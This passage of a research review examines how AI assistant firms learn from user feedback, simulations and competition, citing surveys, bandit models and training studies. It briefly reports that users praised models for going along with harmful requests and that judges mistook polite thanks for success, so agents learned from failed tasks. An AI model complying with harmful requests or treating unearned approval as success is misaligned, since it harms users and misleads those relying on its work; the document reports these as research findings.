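Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that feedback could even do harm. For each test, they took 20,000 conversations, had the stronger model GPT-4o-mini write new answers, and fine-tuned weaker models on those answers. In one version, GPT-4o-mini saw the user's complaint. The table gives the results for one weaker model, Vicuna-7B, with WildChat conversations.

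| Training data | MT-Bench (easier) | WildBench (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Random conversations, feedback ignored | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Conversations with complaints, feedback ignored | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Conversations with complaints, feedback used | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints gave the best score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short, human-written test questions. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, the model scored lower than it had before training. A second model, Mistral-7B, did far better on WildBench when the feedback was ignored, scoring 56.2 with random conversations and 31.8 with the complaints.

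Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow exact instructions less closely. Praise was also unreliable, partly because users praised models for going along with harmful requests. Jin and colleagues' filtering may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Going by either study, a firm with plenty of users still needs either a good reward model or a stronger model to learn from.

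A single message can also call for several different responses. A user might correct a fact, ask for an analogy from cooking, and then request a poem on another subject. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have the model split such messages into parts. The model uses the correction to change how it answers by default, keeps the analogy as an option for suitable cases, and learns nothing from the poem request. The paper reports strong results on two benchmarks for learning from feedback. If this sorting works in practice, a firm can learn more from the users it already has.

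Selecting the right training data matters even more when a model keeps training on its own work. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports 127 simulations in which a small model did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. On a simulated shopping site, a model that trained only on verified successes improved from 13 to 62 points out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own attempts improved at first and then lost most of the gain.

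Polite users caused a different problem. Simulated shoppers sometimes thanked the model for trying and left without buying, and a judge that read their reactions mistook some of these thanks for approval. Three of five models collapsed after the first night, having learned from one to three such failures. Across 97 runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). In a customer-service test where customers couldn't see whether the agent had done the task, 80% of the lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

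Kongsilp's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and learned from a single stream of tasks, so an overnight collapse is much less likely at a firm such as Cursor, which tests each version before release. The results on the number of lessons are more instructive. Models that learned only from explicit verdicts got at most seven lessons in two weeks, none of them a failure, and averaged 42 points, compared with 27 for models that judged themselves. With an improved judge, four of five models stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks, but fell to between 9 and 22 points by day 60 because good lessons were so scarce.

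### What the large providers collect

The default settings of the large assistants suggest that their makers expect some benefit from chat data. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default.

Anthropic had not trained on ordinary consumer chats by default, but in 2025 it began asking users for permission to do so, with the switch already set to "on". It said the data would help it detect harmful content more accurately and improve its models' skills, such as coding, analysis and reasoning. OpenAI says it uses chats to improve its models.

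These policies are weak evidence of how much the data is worth. A firm gives up little by collecting data by default, so it makes sense to do so even if the benefit is small or uncertain. OpenAI's exemption for business customers is stronger evidence, because the company gives up data by offering it. It apparently values those customers' money and trust more than the improvement it could get from their conversations.

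### Quality from other sources

Cursor already knew how to train on live use, so its later models are a good place to look for alternatives. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on a large amount of code, then by reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks. The model made several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each task, and training favoured the better ones.

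Cursor's knowledge of its users still helped. Cursor chose the mix of tasks to match the most common uses of the product, and built its main test from its own engineers' coding sessions. Neither requires a large market share.

*Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor trained its next model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests check the result, so no user or rater has to judge it. Composer 2.5 used the same open-weight base as Composer 2. It came third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. By then, Cursor was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the computing power.

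The main sources of quality depend on a firm's own users to different degrees.

| Source | Role of the firm's own users | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Their payments help to fund it | Cost |
| Synthetic tasks | Their requests indicate which tasks matter | People are hard to simulate |
| Tasks with checkable answers | None needed | Many requests have no checkable answer |
| Paid raters | Their conversations provide realistic cases | Cost, and raters' tastes may differ from users' |
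| Users' reactions | They supply the data directly | Noise, and mistaken approval |

An assistant's own traffic matters least for abilities such as mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. It matters more for tone, guessing what a vague request means, and knowing when to stay silent. The competing-bandits models have a single quality level for each firm, so they can't represent an assistant that matches its rivals in mathematics but is behind them in tone.

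The first row of the table shows a second way that losing users can lower an assistant's quality. A firm with fewer customers has less money for computing power, so it may fall behind even if it learns nothing from chats. Investors or a profitable parent company can replace the lost revenue, but in the theories nothing can replace lost data.

Open-weight models give a rough idea of how much the leading firms' traffic improves their models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on benchmark scores, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A three-month gap would be hard to explain if conversations with hundreds of millions of users were decisive for the abilities these benchmarks measure.

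The evidence is indirect, however, because the models differ in much more than traffic. Moonshot has chatbot users of its own. Makers of open-weight models may train on answers from closed ones, and so pick up some of what the leaders learned from their users. Benchmarks mostly test tasks with checkable answers, for which traffic should matter least. These three factors would make traffic look less valuable than it is. But the leading closed firms also have more computing power, which could account for the whole gap.

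### Returns to user data in web search

Researchers have measured the value of user data much more directly in web search. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2022) kept a small search engine's algorithm the same and varied the amount of user data it could use. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's. The overall difference in quality between the engines came from less popular queries.

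This makes sense if an engine needs a certain number of clicks on each query to learn which results people want. Suppose a small engine has a tenth of the leader's traffic. If the leader gets a query 10,000 times a day, the small engine gets it 1,000 times, which is probably plenty. If the leader gets it ten times, the small engine gets it once. Many queries are this rare. The trial court's 2024 ruling against Google cited a comparison of 3.7 million distinct queries on Google and Bing, in which 93% had appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

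Using Yahoo search logs, Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi (2023) also found, in *Complementarities in Learning from Data*, that results for a query improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when Yahoo had more data on those people. The theories treat learning about individual users and learning across users as separate, but here they reinforced each other.

Two other studies found smaller effects. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker, 2017) examined changes that regulators had prompted in how long search engines kept their logs, and found little evidence that shorter storage made results less accurate. That result concerns old data, though, and a small engine also lacks the recent data that an engine still has after deleting its old logs. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues, 2025)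 estimated that sharing Google's query and click data with Microsoft may do little for Bing's market share.

These findings are compatible because more data can greatly improve the results for a rare query without changing the average search enough for people to switch engines. In the 100-user example, this means the leader's data advantage is small for most users but large for those with unusual needs.

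Assistants may suffer less from this problem than search engines do. Clicks on one query do little to improve a search engine's results for an unrelated one, but a language model uses the same weights for every request, so what it learns from one can improve its answers to others. The gains among Tencent's outside users are an example. Dong and colleagues expect the opposite, because much professional knowledge exists only in private projects and never reaches the internet. Which view is right depends on whether difficult requests require general skill, which a small firm can develop in simulation, or facts that only users have, which a firm with more users will see more of.

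### What the firm has tried

The theories give another reason why the number of users is a poor measure of a firm's data. In the A/B example, a greedy firm that has given 10,000 answers in style A can estimate its 60% satisfaction rate with a standard error of half a percentage point. A million answers would reduce the error to a twentieth of a point, but the extra 990,000 would barely help the firm choose between A and B, because they contain no information about B. A rival that has tried B on a hundred users has more useful data. For the same reason, data from a head start helped an exploring incumbent more than a greedy one in the simulations by Aridor and colleagues.

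Search logs are limited in the same way, since people can click only on results the engine has shown them. Cursor's live-training loops partly avoid this, because the model's answers vary at random and users react to the differences. But this variation stays close to what the model already does, and the method can reward only answers the model has given. A kind of answer that the model almost never gives will therefore almost never earn a reward, however many people use the model.

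## Do users of assistants switch on quality?

A firm that tries an unfamiliar kind of answer risks losing users, and the response function determines how many. Which of the three response functions fits real users depends on how many people stay with an assistant that is clearly worse and how many switch when the difference in quality is small. The evidence on both is indirect and comes from surveys, app data and blind comparisons of answers.

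### One main assistant and an occasional second

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Jennifer Zou, of the company Profound, recruited them through an online panel and weighted their answers by age and education to match the AI-using population. A person's main assistant is the one they use for most of their tasks.

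| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Main users as a share of all its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 33% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% | 12% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 21% |
| Meta AI | 21% | 0.6% | 3% |

Four in five people had tried a second assistant, but only 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), a smaller survey, found that trying several assistants was just as common. It collected 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. Of the 170 people who gave complete answers about their use, 82% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months. The paper draws a stronger conclusion, that switching costs are negligible, but this doesn't follow, because people can easily open a second assistant even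 if moving their habits and history to it would be hard. The sample also consists largely of developers, students and other heavy users, and PYMNTS (2026) reports that heavy users try several assistants while light users stay with one they know.

Awan and colleagues also asked how satisfied people were. ChatGPT scored 3.78 out of 5, Claude 3.80 and DeepSeek 3.78. If these scores measured quality and users chose on quality alone, SoftMax would divide them about evenly. But in Zou's survey, ChatGPT has eight times as many main users as Claude. Something besides satisfaction must be keeping people with ChatGPT, although each product was rated only by its own users, and those it disappointed may already have left.

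One possible explanation is which assistant a person tried first. The 100 ChatGPT users who had started with it gave it 4.16 on average, and the 39 who had started elsewhere gave it 2.82. Awan and colleagues attribute this difference to habit. However, the 39 may have started with another assistant because they already had different tastes.

Users' answers to a question about prices give a rough idea of how many would leave. When asked about a 25% price rise, 44% of 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would go to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI tools. So about two-thirds would stay with ChatGPT. The question was hypothetical, and people notice a higher bill more easily than a slightly worse assistant, so fewer would probably leave over a small drop in quality.

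The HardMax theorem also assumes that users know each firm's learning algorithm, but about 60% of Zou's respondents didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations at all.

### What a launch does to rivals

If users followed quality closely, a strong new model should take users from its competitors. In *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues looked for this effect in worldwide mobile-app data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. They compared the 30 days before and after each of 15 launches. Total daily users rose every time, by 13.7% on average. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Claude's daily users doubled and ChatGPT's also increased.

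This is far from a death spiral, but Cohen and colleagues warn that the data can't show that launches caused the growth. The market was already expanding, some of the 30-day windows overlapped, and launches bring press coverage. We also can't tell from a firm's total number of users how many switched, since a firm that loses five million users to a rival and gains ten million newcomers still grows. ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 89% to 79% over the study period, while its number of daily users more than tripled.

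In late February 2026, millions of people moved towards Claude in protest at OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026). OpenAI's total number of users stayed roughly flat, which Daniel McCarthy, one of the study's researchers, sees as evidence of an expanding market. It could equally mean that newcomers replaced the people who left. The protest shows that many users can move quickly, but their reason wasn't the quality of the answers.

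Cohen and colleagues expect the peaceful coexistence to end as growth slows and investors become more cautious. Once most people who want an assistant have one, a firm can grow mainly by taking users or requests from rivals, and it will lose more by falling behind. So far the shifts have been gradual, whereas under HardMax the whole market would have gone to whichever assistant was ahead. EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* reports a YouGov survey in which the share of American AI users who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 points between February and July 2026, to 33.7%. Gemini's share rose by 6.8 points, to 18.2%.

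Software developers probably respond more sharply to quality. Many buy access to models through OpenRouter, a marketplace where changing models takes little effort. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's buyers as the segment most sensitive to price and capability. Fradkin (2025) found that new models gain users quickly and level off within weeks, and that some releases mostly take demand from competing models while others mostly attract new users.

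Yet even these buyers don't all choose the model with the best performance for its price. According to data cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. Buyers may have paid more for reliability, to avoid the work of switching, or because they needed the last 10% of performance.

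### Tastes when the brand is hidden

LMArena is a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models chosen at random, and vote for the one they prefer. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used about 85,000 of these votes to estimate what people value in an answer. The model assigns each answer a value $V$, based on the capabilities of the language model that wrote it and on features such as length, tone and formatting. If the user votes for one of the two answers, the chance that A wins is

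$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}.$$

This is a SoftMax response function, and the estimates give its slope. A lead of 10 points on a 100-point index of benchmark scores adds about 0.34 to $V$. With everything else equal, the more capable model wins 58% of such votes with a 10-point lead and 74% with a 30-point lead. The formula assumes a smooth response, so the estimates can't prove that it is smooth. But if voters all wanted the same thing and reliably recognised it, the estimated slope would be much steeper.

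A vote on one answer is noisier than a choice of assistant. Someone who compared the two models on 100 requests, with independent noise each time, would prefer the more capable one on most of them about 95% of the time. People who test assistants side by side may come close to HardMax, while those who have tried only one have little basis for comparison.

Caoui found that people largely agree on the value of capability and disagree mainly about style. The average person prefers longer answers, but the estimated spread of tastes implies that about a quarter prefer shorter ones on a typical request. Roughly 40% would rather not have a table. No single style is best for all users, so a firm that tries a new one will annoy some and please others, whereas the explorer in the A/B example looks worse to everyone. This makes exploring style less dangerous than the HardMax theorem implies.

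Caoui used the same estimates to calculate consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. Between July 2024 and July 2025, it rose by 38% per user if people choose the best model for each request, and by 54% if they stay with one firm. If surplus started at $98 a month, as another study estimated, these increases are worth about $37 and $53 a month. Better capabilities account for 61% of the gain for the average user.

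Users did well while several firms competed, but nobody knows how they would have done over the same year under a monopolist or in a better-designed market. The calculation also assumes that people use the assistant that suits them best. LMArena's voters are unusually technical and attentive to differences between answers, so Caoui suggests that the estimated gains may be upper limits.

A blind vote also leaves out much of what keeps people with an assistant. The voter sees no brand or price, has no stored history to lose, and has no email or office software linked to the assistant. The votes therefore measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another when they lose nothing by switching.

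### Habit, defaults and memory

Factors that a blind test omits bring users to a firm whatever its present quality. A firm can attract many people by placing its assistant inside a product they already use. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) gives the examples of Gemini in Google Search and Meta AI in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Meta claims a billion monthly users for Meta AI, but Epoch AI notes that some may have opened it by accident.

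Such placement seems better at getting people to try an assistant than at making them rely on it. A fifth of Zou's respondents had used Meta AI in the past month, but fewer than 1% used it as their main assistant. Bill Pink of the survey company Morning Consult reports that Meta AI and Apple Intelligence are losing ground in consumers' minds despite their distribution. Cohen and colleagues found that 17% of the Gemini app's monthly users opened it on a given day in December 2025, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

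At work, someone else may choose the assistant. In Zou's survey, only 28% of people who use a paid version of Copilot pay for it themselves, and the rest get it through an employer or school. Those people can use another assistant for personal use, but a small difference in quality won't change the employer's contract.

Memory ties people to an assistant more gradually. In *One Is Not Enough*, an interview study from 2026, a participant avoided switching to another assistant for hobbies because "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds", and teaching a new one would take too much effort. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that such barriers to switching concentrate the market, and that a right to move one's history to another assistant would lower them. In the model of *Beyond Provenance* (2026), however, portability and competition make stored memories more widely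 available at first but reduce the stock of them in the long run.

In the theory's market with random users, both firms get equal numbers of users who choose without regard to quality. Habit and defaults divide such users less evenly. Suppose that out of every 100 users, 60 always use firm 1, 10 always use firm 2, and 30 pick the better one. Firm 2 tries style B on its loyal users and finds that it satisfies 90%, while firm 1 stays with style A, which satisfies 60%. The 30 mobile users move to firm 2, but firm 1's 60 loyal users stay. Average satisfaction is 72%, although it would be 90% if everyone got style B.

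Firm 1, like the incumbent in the 100-user market, could have explored more safely than its rival but had less need to. A newcomer with no loyal users most needs a better style but has nobody to try it on. Free users can therefore support exploration and also protect a poor product in the same market.

### Using several assistants

Someone who uses two assistants gives data to both firms. If they ask both assistants the same question, each firm gets a reaction to its own answer. Another participant in *One Is Not Enough* took an essay from ChatGPT and had Claude polish the writing. In such a case, the second firm can see what its rival's model wrote and what the user still wanted changed.

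Multi-homing also divides the market by task. Claude is the main assistant for 7% of Zou's respondents, and ChatGPT leads it by eight to one. Among respondents who use AI for coding, ChatGPT has 39%, Claude 33% and Gemini 15%. A data feedback loop could favour one firm in coding and another in personal advice, and a firm that loses general users may still get plenty of data in its speciality. The percentages are shares of people, not messages, so the amounts of data could differ more.

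Losing a user is also less permanent than in the simulations, where the losing firm's reputation stopped changing because nobody tried it again. A person who keeps both assistants can send one request to the other assistant today and come back tomorrow. This means a bad experiment does the firm less harm in the long run, but the firm can lose the user's next request more easily.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that a growing number of firms used several AI models, but that most still concentrated on one. They take this as a sign that firms are experimenting with several models rather than relying on them long term.

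### Software that chooses for the user

Most people don't compare assistants on every request, but software can. A router is a program that sends each request to one of several models. Some routers work within a single firm. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. Such routing doesn't directly affect which firm gets the user. A router that covers several firms and always picks the highest-scoring model would impose HardMax on all its users at once.

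Such a router would itself be a greedy bandit learner. It gets no new results from a model it never picks, so it can't discover that the model has improved. If it tried other models on one request in a hundred, it would send them users regardless of their past results. In the 1,000-user A/B market, that share was enough for the exploring firm to win most users. The router's designer therefore strongly influences whether the firms it routes to can explore and still compete.

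Routers don't necessarily choose the best value for money either. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) found that they often pick expensive models when cheaper ones would do equally well, which favours the firms that sell the expensive ones.

A personal agent could compare offers from competing platforms on the user's behalf. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, studied when this helps. In their model, each platform recommends an item and can exaggerate how well it suits the user. The agent sees every platform's claim but learns the true value of only the item the user takes. It uses what it learns to correct that platform's later claims for past exaggeration, and chooses by a softmax rule.

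If the agent makes no such corrections, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims to have the perfect item. The agent can't tell them apart and chooses at random. With corrections, Zheng and colleagues proved that the user's average benefit from leaving a single original platform is at least

$$\text{Gain} - \left(\frac{n\Psi}{T} + \frac{\delta}{2\nu}\right).$$

Here Gain is the benefit the user would get if all claims were accurate, $n$ is the number of platforms, and $T$ is the number of requests. $\Psi$ measures the benefit lost while learning how far to trust one platform, $\delta$ measures how much that platform's exaggeration varies, and $\nu$ measures how random the agent's choices are.

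With the paper's main simulation settings, $\Psi$ is about 13.4. If Gain is 0.12 and each platform's exaggeration stays constant, the formula guarantees a benefit after about 450 requests with four platforms, and after about 1,800 with sixteen. More platforms don't automatically help, because the user has to learn how far to trust each one. The guarantee is conservative, and users in one simulation began to benefit much earlier.

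In a simulated market with sixteen platforms that learned how much to exaggerate, users gained 0.048 on average after 4,096 requests, but about a third were still worse off than on their original platform. When the researchers used data on musical instruments sold by Amazon, they found no clear benefit. The platforms' offers were so similar that always taking the best item would have gained users only 0.039, less than the 0.046 they lost to the randomness of the agent's choices.

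Access to several platforms therefore helps most when they offer substantially different things and the agent has many chances to check their claims. A less random agent follows quality more closely, but changes in exaggeration also mislead it more easily, as the last term of the formula shows. Platforms in this model can't improve their items, so the model doesn't establish whether they would explore more or less when agents do the choosing.

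### Paying users to take the risk

A firm could compensate users for the 0.12 satisfactory answers they expect to lose in each trial of style B, as sellers do through prices in Bergemann and Välimäki's models. The compensation could be very small. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for 300 answers, of which 60% are satisfactory. That is about 11 cents per satisfactory answer. If the firm uses style B for one answer in a hundred, the subscriber expects to lose 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 satisfactory answers a month, worth about 4 cents. Under HardMax, even this loss would, without compensation, drive everyone to a rival that never experiments.

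Zou's survey suggests a much weaker response. Respondents chose repeatedly between hypothetical plans with different prices and privacy terms, and a price difference of one dollar changed the chance of choosing a plan by about one percentage point. At that rate, a difference of 4 cents would change the choice of about one user in 2,500. People may be more careful with real money, and users would need far more compensation than this average suggests to accept a trial that risks serious harm.

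A discount is harder to give when the service is already free, and Cohen and colleagues estimate that over 90% of ChatGPT's users never pay. A firm could still compensate these users with a higher message limit or access to a better model. These would have some value, since 9% of the complaints that Awan and colleagues collected were about usage limits.

A firm may also have to pay for permission to use the results. Zou's respondents valued a promise not to train on their conversations at $2.97 a month, far more than the 4 cents for the occasional trial. A cheaper plan for people who allow training could compensate them for both. The firm would then get data mainly from users who care less about privacy or more about money.

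Business customers who pay by use are easier to reward with a lower price. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run price elasticity just above one, meaning a 10% price cut increases use by slightly more than 10%. A discount on a new model would leave revenue about the same, but the firm would have to pay for the extra computing. It would also need permission to learn from those requests if, like OpenAI, it doesn't train on business data by default.

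In an opt-in preview, some users agree to try an unfinished version in return for early access, while everyone else keeps the current one. In the A/B example, one volunteer would be enough to determine whether style B is better. LMArena similarly tests some models before their release and gives voters free answers in return for their judgement.

However, volunteers may not want the same things as other users. Caoui found that people value complex language in answers about mathematics and coding but mostly dislike it in practical advice. If developers make up most of a preview's users, the firm could adopt a style that suits them but disappoints people who come for advice. Paying a random sample of ordinary users would avoid this, but it would cost more than accepting volunteers.

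### How to measure the response function

Firms already vary quality between groups of users when they run A/B tests, and they can estimate how users respond by tracking how many requests each group sends over the following months. Small differences between versions would show how sharply usage responds to quality when the gap is near zero. Leaving a random group on an old model as competitors improve would show how many people stay with an assistant that is clearly behind.

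The firm's own records don't show where the missing requests went. To find out, researchers would need a panel of people who agree to share their use of all assistants across phones and computers. The panel would also have to run long enough to detect people who leave only after several bad answers.

Outages reveal little about how users respond to a slightly worse assistant, because during an outage the assistant doesn't work at all. Researchers could see which assistant users choose instead, but several services may fail together. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* describes an incident in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down for more than an hour.

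Separating habit from preference would take a different experiment. A phone maker could randomize the default assistant, or a firm could offer a random group an easy way to import memories from a competitor. If many more people in that group switched, stored memory had been keeping them from switching. If few did, they probably stayed out of habit or because they preferred the assistant they had.

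## Must live users pay for exploration?

In the A/B example, the first user to get style B loses 0.12 satisfactory answers on average. Competition discourages exploration in the bandit model because a firm has to impose that loss on a user who could switch to a rival. The maker of a language model has other ways to learn about style B, so it may not face this problem.

### What the greedy result needs

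Several obvious differences between assistants and the basic model don't matter, because Aridor and colleagues extend their results to many richer versions of the bandit problem with little or no change to the proofs.

| How assistants differ from the basic model | Does the HardMax theorem survive? |
|---|---|
| Every request is different | Yes, if requests come from a fixed distribution |
| Users send corrections as well as a yes or a no | Yes, if the correction depends only on the request and the answer |
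| The firm knows that similar answers get similar reactions | Yes |
| A satisfied user brings in more money than a dissatisfied one | Yes |
| The mix of requests changes over time | The proof doesn't cover this |
| Firms change their methods in response to each other | The proof doesn't cover this |

The theorem does depend on two other premises. Exploring must lower what users get now, and a firm without users must get no data.

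Suppose that a firm tests style B before it opens, on people or software that can't leave for a rival. The test correctly identifies which kind B is with probability $q$. If $q$ is above two-thirds, the firm should act on the result, and its first user can then expect

$$0.36 + 0.36\,q.$$

A perfect test raises this to 0.72, and a test that is right 80% of the time raises it to 0.648. A greedy rival that ran no test offers 0.60. Under HardMax, the firm that tested B gets every user from the start, so the theorem no longer holds and the sudden-death property now hurts the firm that didn't explore.

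If the test is right less than two-thirds of the time, the firm does best to ignore it and use style A. The strength of the objection to the bandit model therefore depends on how accurate the available substitutes for live users are.

### Extra attempts on a saved copy

An office assistant that prepares a spreadsheet usually gets one reaction to one attempt. The user then moves on, so nobody learns whether another approach would have worked better. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) call this an "exploration bottleneck" in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*. Their remedy, Self-Rewarded Exploration, has five steps.

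1. The system saves a copy of the files and the rest of the working environment before the agent starts.
2. The agent does the task once and delivers the result. The user responds with a score and a comment.
3. When the computer is free, the agent attempts the same task seven more times, each time in a separate copy of the saved environment.
4. A frozen copy of the original model writes a checklist based on the task, the delivered attempt and the user's feedback. It then scores the seven extra attempts against the checklist.
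5. Training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

The user sees only the first attempt, so the other seven can go badly without harming the user. The group average excludes the user's score because the model scores more leniently than the user does. In a sample of 100 tasks, 54 of the delivered attempts were clearly better than average, but mixing the two kinds of score would have rated 29 of those as below average.

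Tan and colleagues tested the method on 4,200 tasks in office work and AI research. The agent learned from 3,800 of them in sequence and was then tested on the other 400. The table gives a small Gemma 4 model's scores, out of 100, on the 200 research tasks in that final test.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 21.3 |
| Delivered attempts only | 37.0 |
| Delivered attempts only, with twice as many updates | 38.4 |
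| Seven extra attempts, checklist written without user feedback | 37.4 |
| Seven extra attempts, checklist written with user feedback | 41.2 |

The full method did best, and a second run with the tasks in a different order scored 40.7. The advantage was smaller on office tasks, where the full method scored 46.8 and learning from delivered attempts alone scored 44.5. With three extra attempts per research task instead of seven, the score was only 33.9, which was worse than with no private exploration. Seven extra attempts per task took only about a third more time than learning from delivered attempts alone, because much of the extra work ran in parallel with training.

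The fourth row of the table bears on the second premise. A model that graded its own extra attempts, without user feedback, did about as well as one that learned from 1,800 user reactions. Language models also wrote the tasks from published research papers and their code. A firm without users could therefore have produced both the tasks and the training signal.

Self-marking can also go wrong. Tan and colleagues split the shortfall from the best possible attempt into two parts. The coverage gap, $C_K$, is the loss because none of the $K$ attempts was as good as it could have been. The selection error is the loss because the model's scores pick the wrong attempt out of the $K$. If every score is off by at most $\epsilon$, apart from a constant that is the same for all attempts at a task, the selection error is at most $2\epsilon$. This worst case occurs when the model underrates the best attempt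 by $\epsilon$ and overrates a weaker one by $\epsilon$. Extra attempts are therefore certain to help, on average, if

$$C_1 - C_K > 2\epsilon.$$

In the sample of 100 tasks, a single attempt averaged 29.9 points and the best of seven averaged 60.1. The gain in coverage was about 30 points, so the guarantee holds if no score is off by more than 15. When the model chose among the seven by its own scores, the average was 50.2 points with user feedback in the checklist and 44.1 without it. Scoring errors cancelled a third of the gain with feedback and more than half without it, while choosing at random would have cancelled all of it.

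The evidence has two main limits. A larger language model with a hidden marking scheme stood in for users, and it is more consistent than real people. The researchers also left out skills that require network access. An agent can rebuild a spreadsheet seven times in private, but it can't send a client seven versions of an email and see how the client responds to each.

### Simulated users, paid raters and staff

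To try a new way of talking to people without testing it on live users, a firm needs a substitute for them. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained models to play the user, based on about 130,000 real ChatGPT conversations. Before writing each message, the simulated user produces a hidden assessment of the assistant's last answer, including a rating from 1 to 5. A firm can then train an assistant on these ratings. In the researchers' experiments, this worked about as well as using a separate model to judge the answers and took less than half the computing power.

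The simulators' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.39 to 0.45 with the reference ratings, depending on the simulator's size. If the ratings followed bell curves, a simulator with a correlation of 0.45 would rank two randomly chosen answers correctly about 65% of the time. A single comparison would then be slightly below the two-thirds accuracy needed to act on a test in the A/B example. But simulated conversations are easy to repeat, and the majority result of 101 independent comparisons would almost always be right.

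However, the comparisons are not independent if the simulator has a bias. If it favours a cheerful tone more than real people do, it will do so in every conversation, so running more conversations won't help. In Self-Rewarded Exploration, an error is harmless if it affects all attempts equally, but not if it favours one style over another. The second kind is more likely here because the simulator learned from reactions to the answers that ChatGPT happened to give. The reference ratings are also indirect evidence, since a Gemini model produced them by reading the conversations. Naous and colleagues report that, on conversations that real users had rated, their simulators agreed with people better than untrained models of the same size did.

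Cursor trains mostly in simulation but corrects that training with live use because, as Jackson and colleagues write, it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it.

Firms can test answers on paid raters, who are real people but not customers the firm could lose over a bad answer. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that collecting many good comparisons between answers is expensive and slow. A firm that explores this way spends money instead of losing users, so one with few users but rich investors can afford it.

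Choosing comparisons carefully could reduce the number needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) built a training method that tracks how uncertain its reward model is and looks for the most informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labelled comparisons, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers expect a thousandfold reduction with a million comparisons. Some of the measured reduction may come from updating the model as choices come in, whereas the standard method learns from a fixed collection.

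Firms can also have their own staff use a new version first. Unlike raters, staff bring their own real tasks and can use the product for weeks. But a software company's employees are a poor sample of people who want advice about a rash or a divorce.

### Exploration by accident

Even a firm that never plans an experiment gets some variety, because a model chooses its words partly at random. Common training methods preserve part of this variety by penalising the model for moving too far from an earlier version, called the reference model. If the reference model gives answer $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a)$ and the firm estimates its reward as $r(a)$, the trained model gives it with probability

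$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{\eta\, r(a)}.$$

The number $\eta$ sets how far training may move the model from the reference. When $\eta$ is large, the model mostly gives the answers that look best.

Suppose that the reference model uses style B in 10% of answers and $\eta$ is 20. While B's expected satisfaction is 0.48, the trained model still uses B in about 1% of answers. This unplanned trial gives each user about 0.0012 fewer satisfactory answers on average. If B turns out to satisfy 90% of users, its share of answers rises to 98%.

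*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of accidental exploration can be enough in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between answers. If a learner always acts on its current estimates, its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In an ordinary bandit problem, such a learner can keep choosing a worse option forever.

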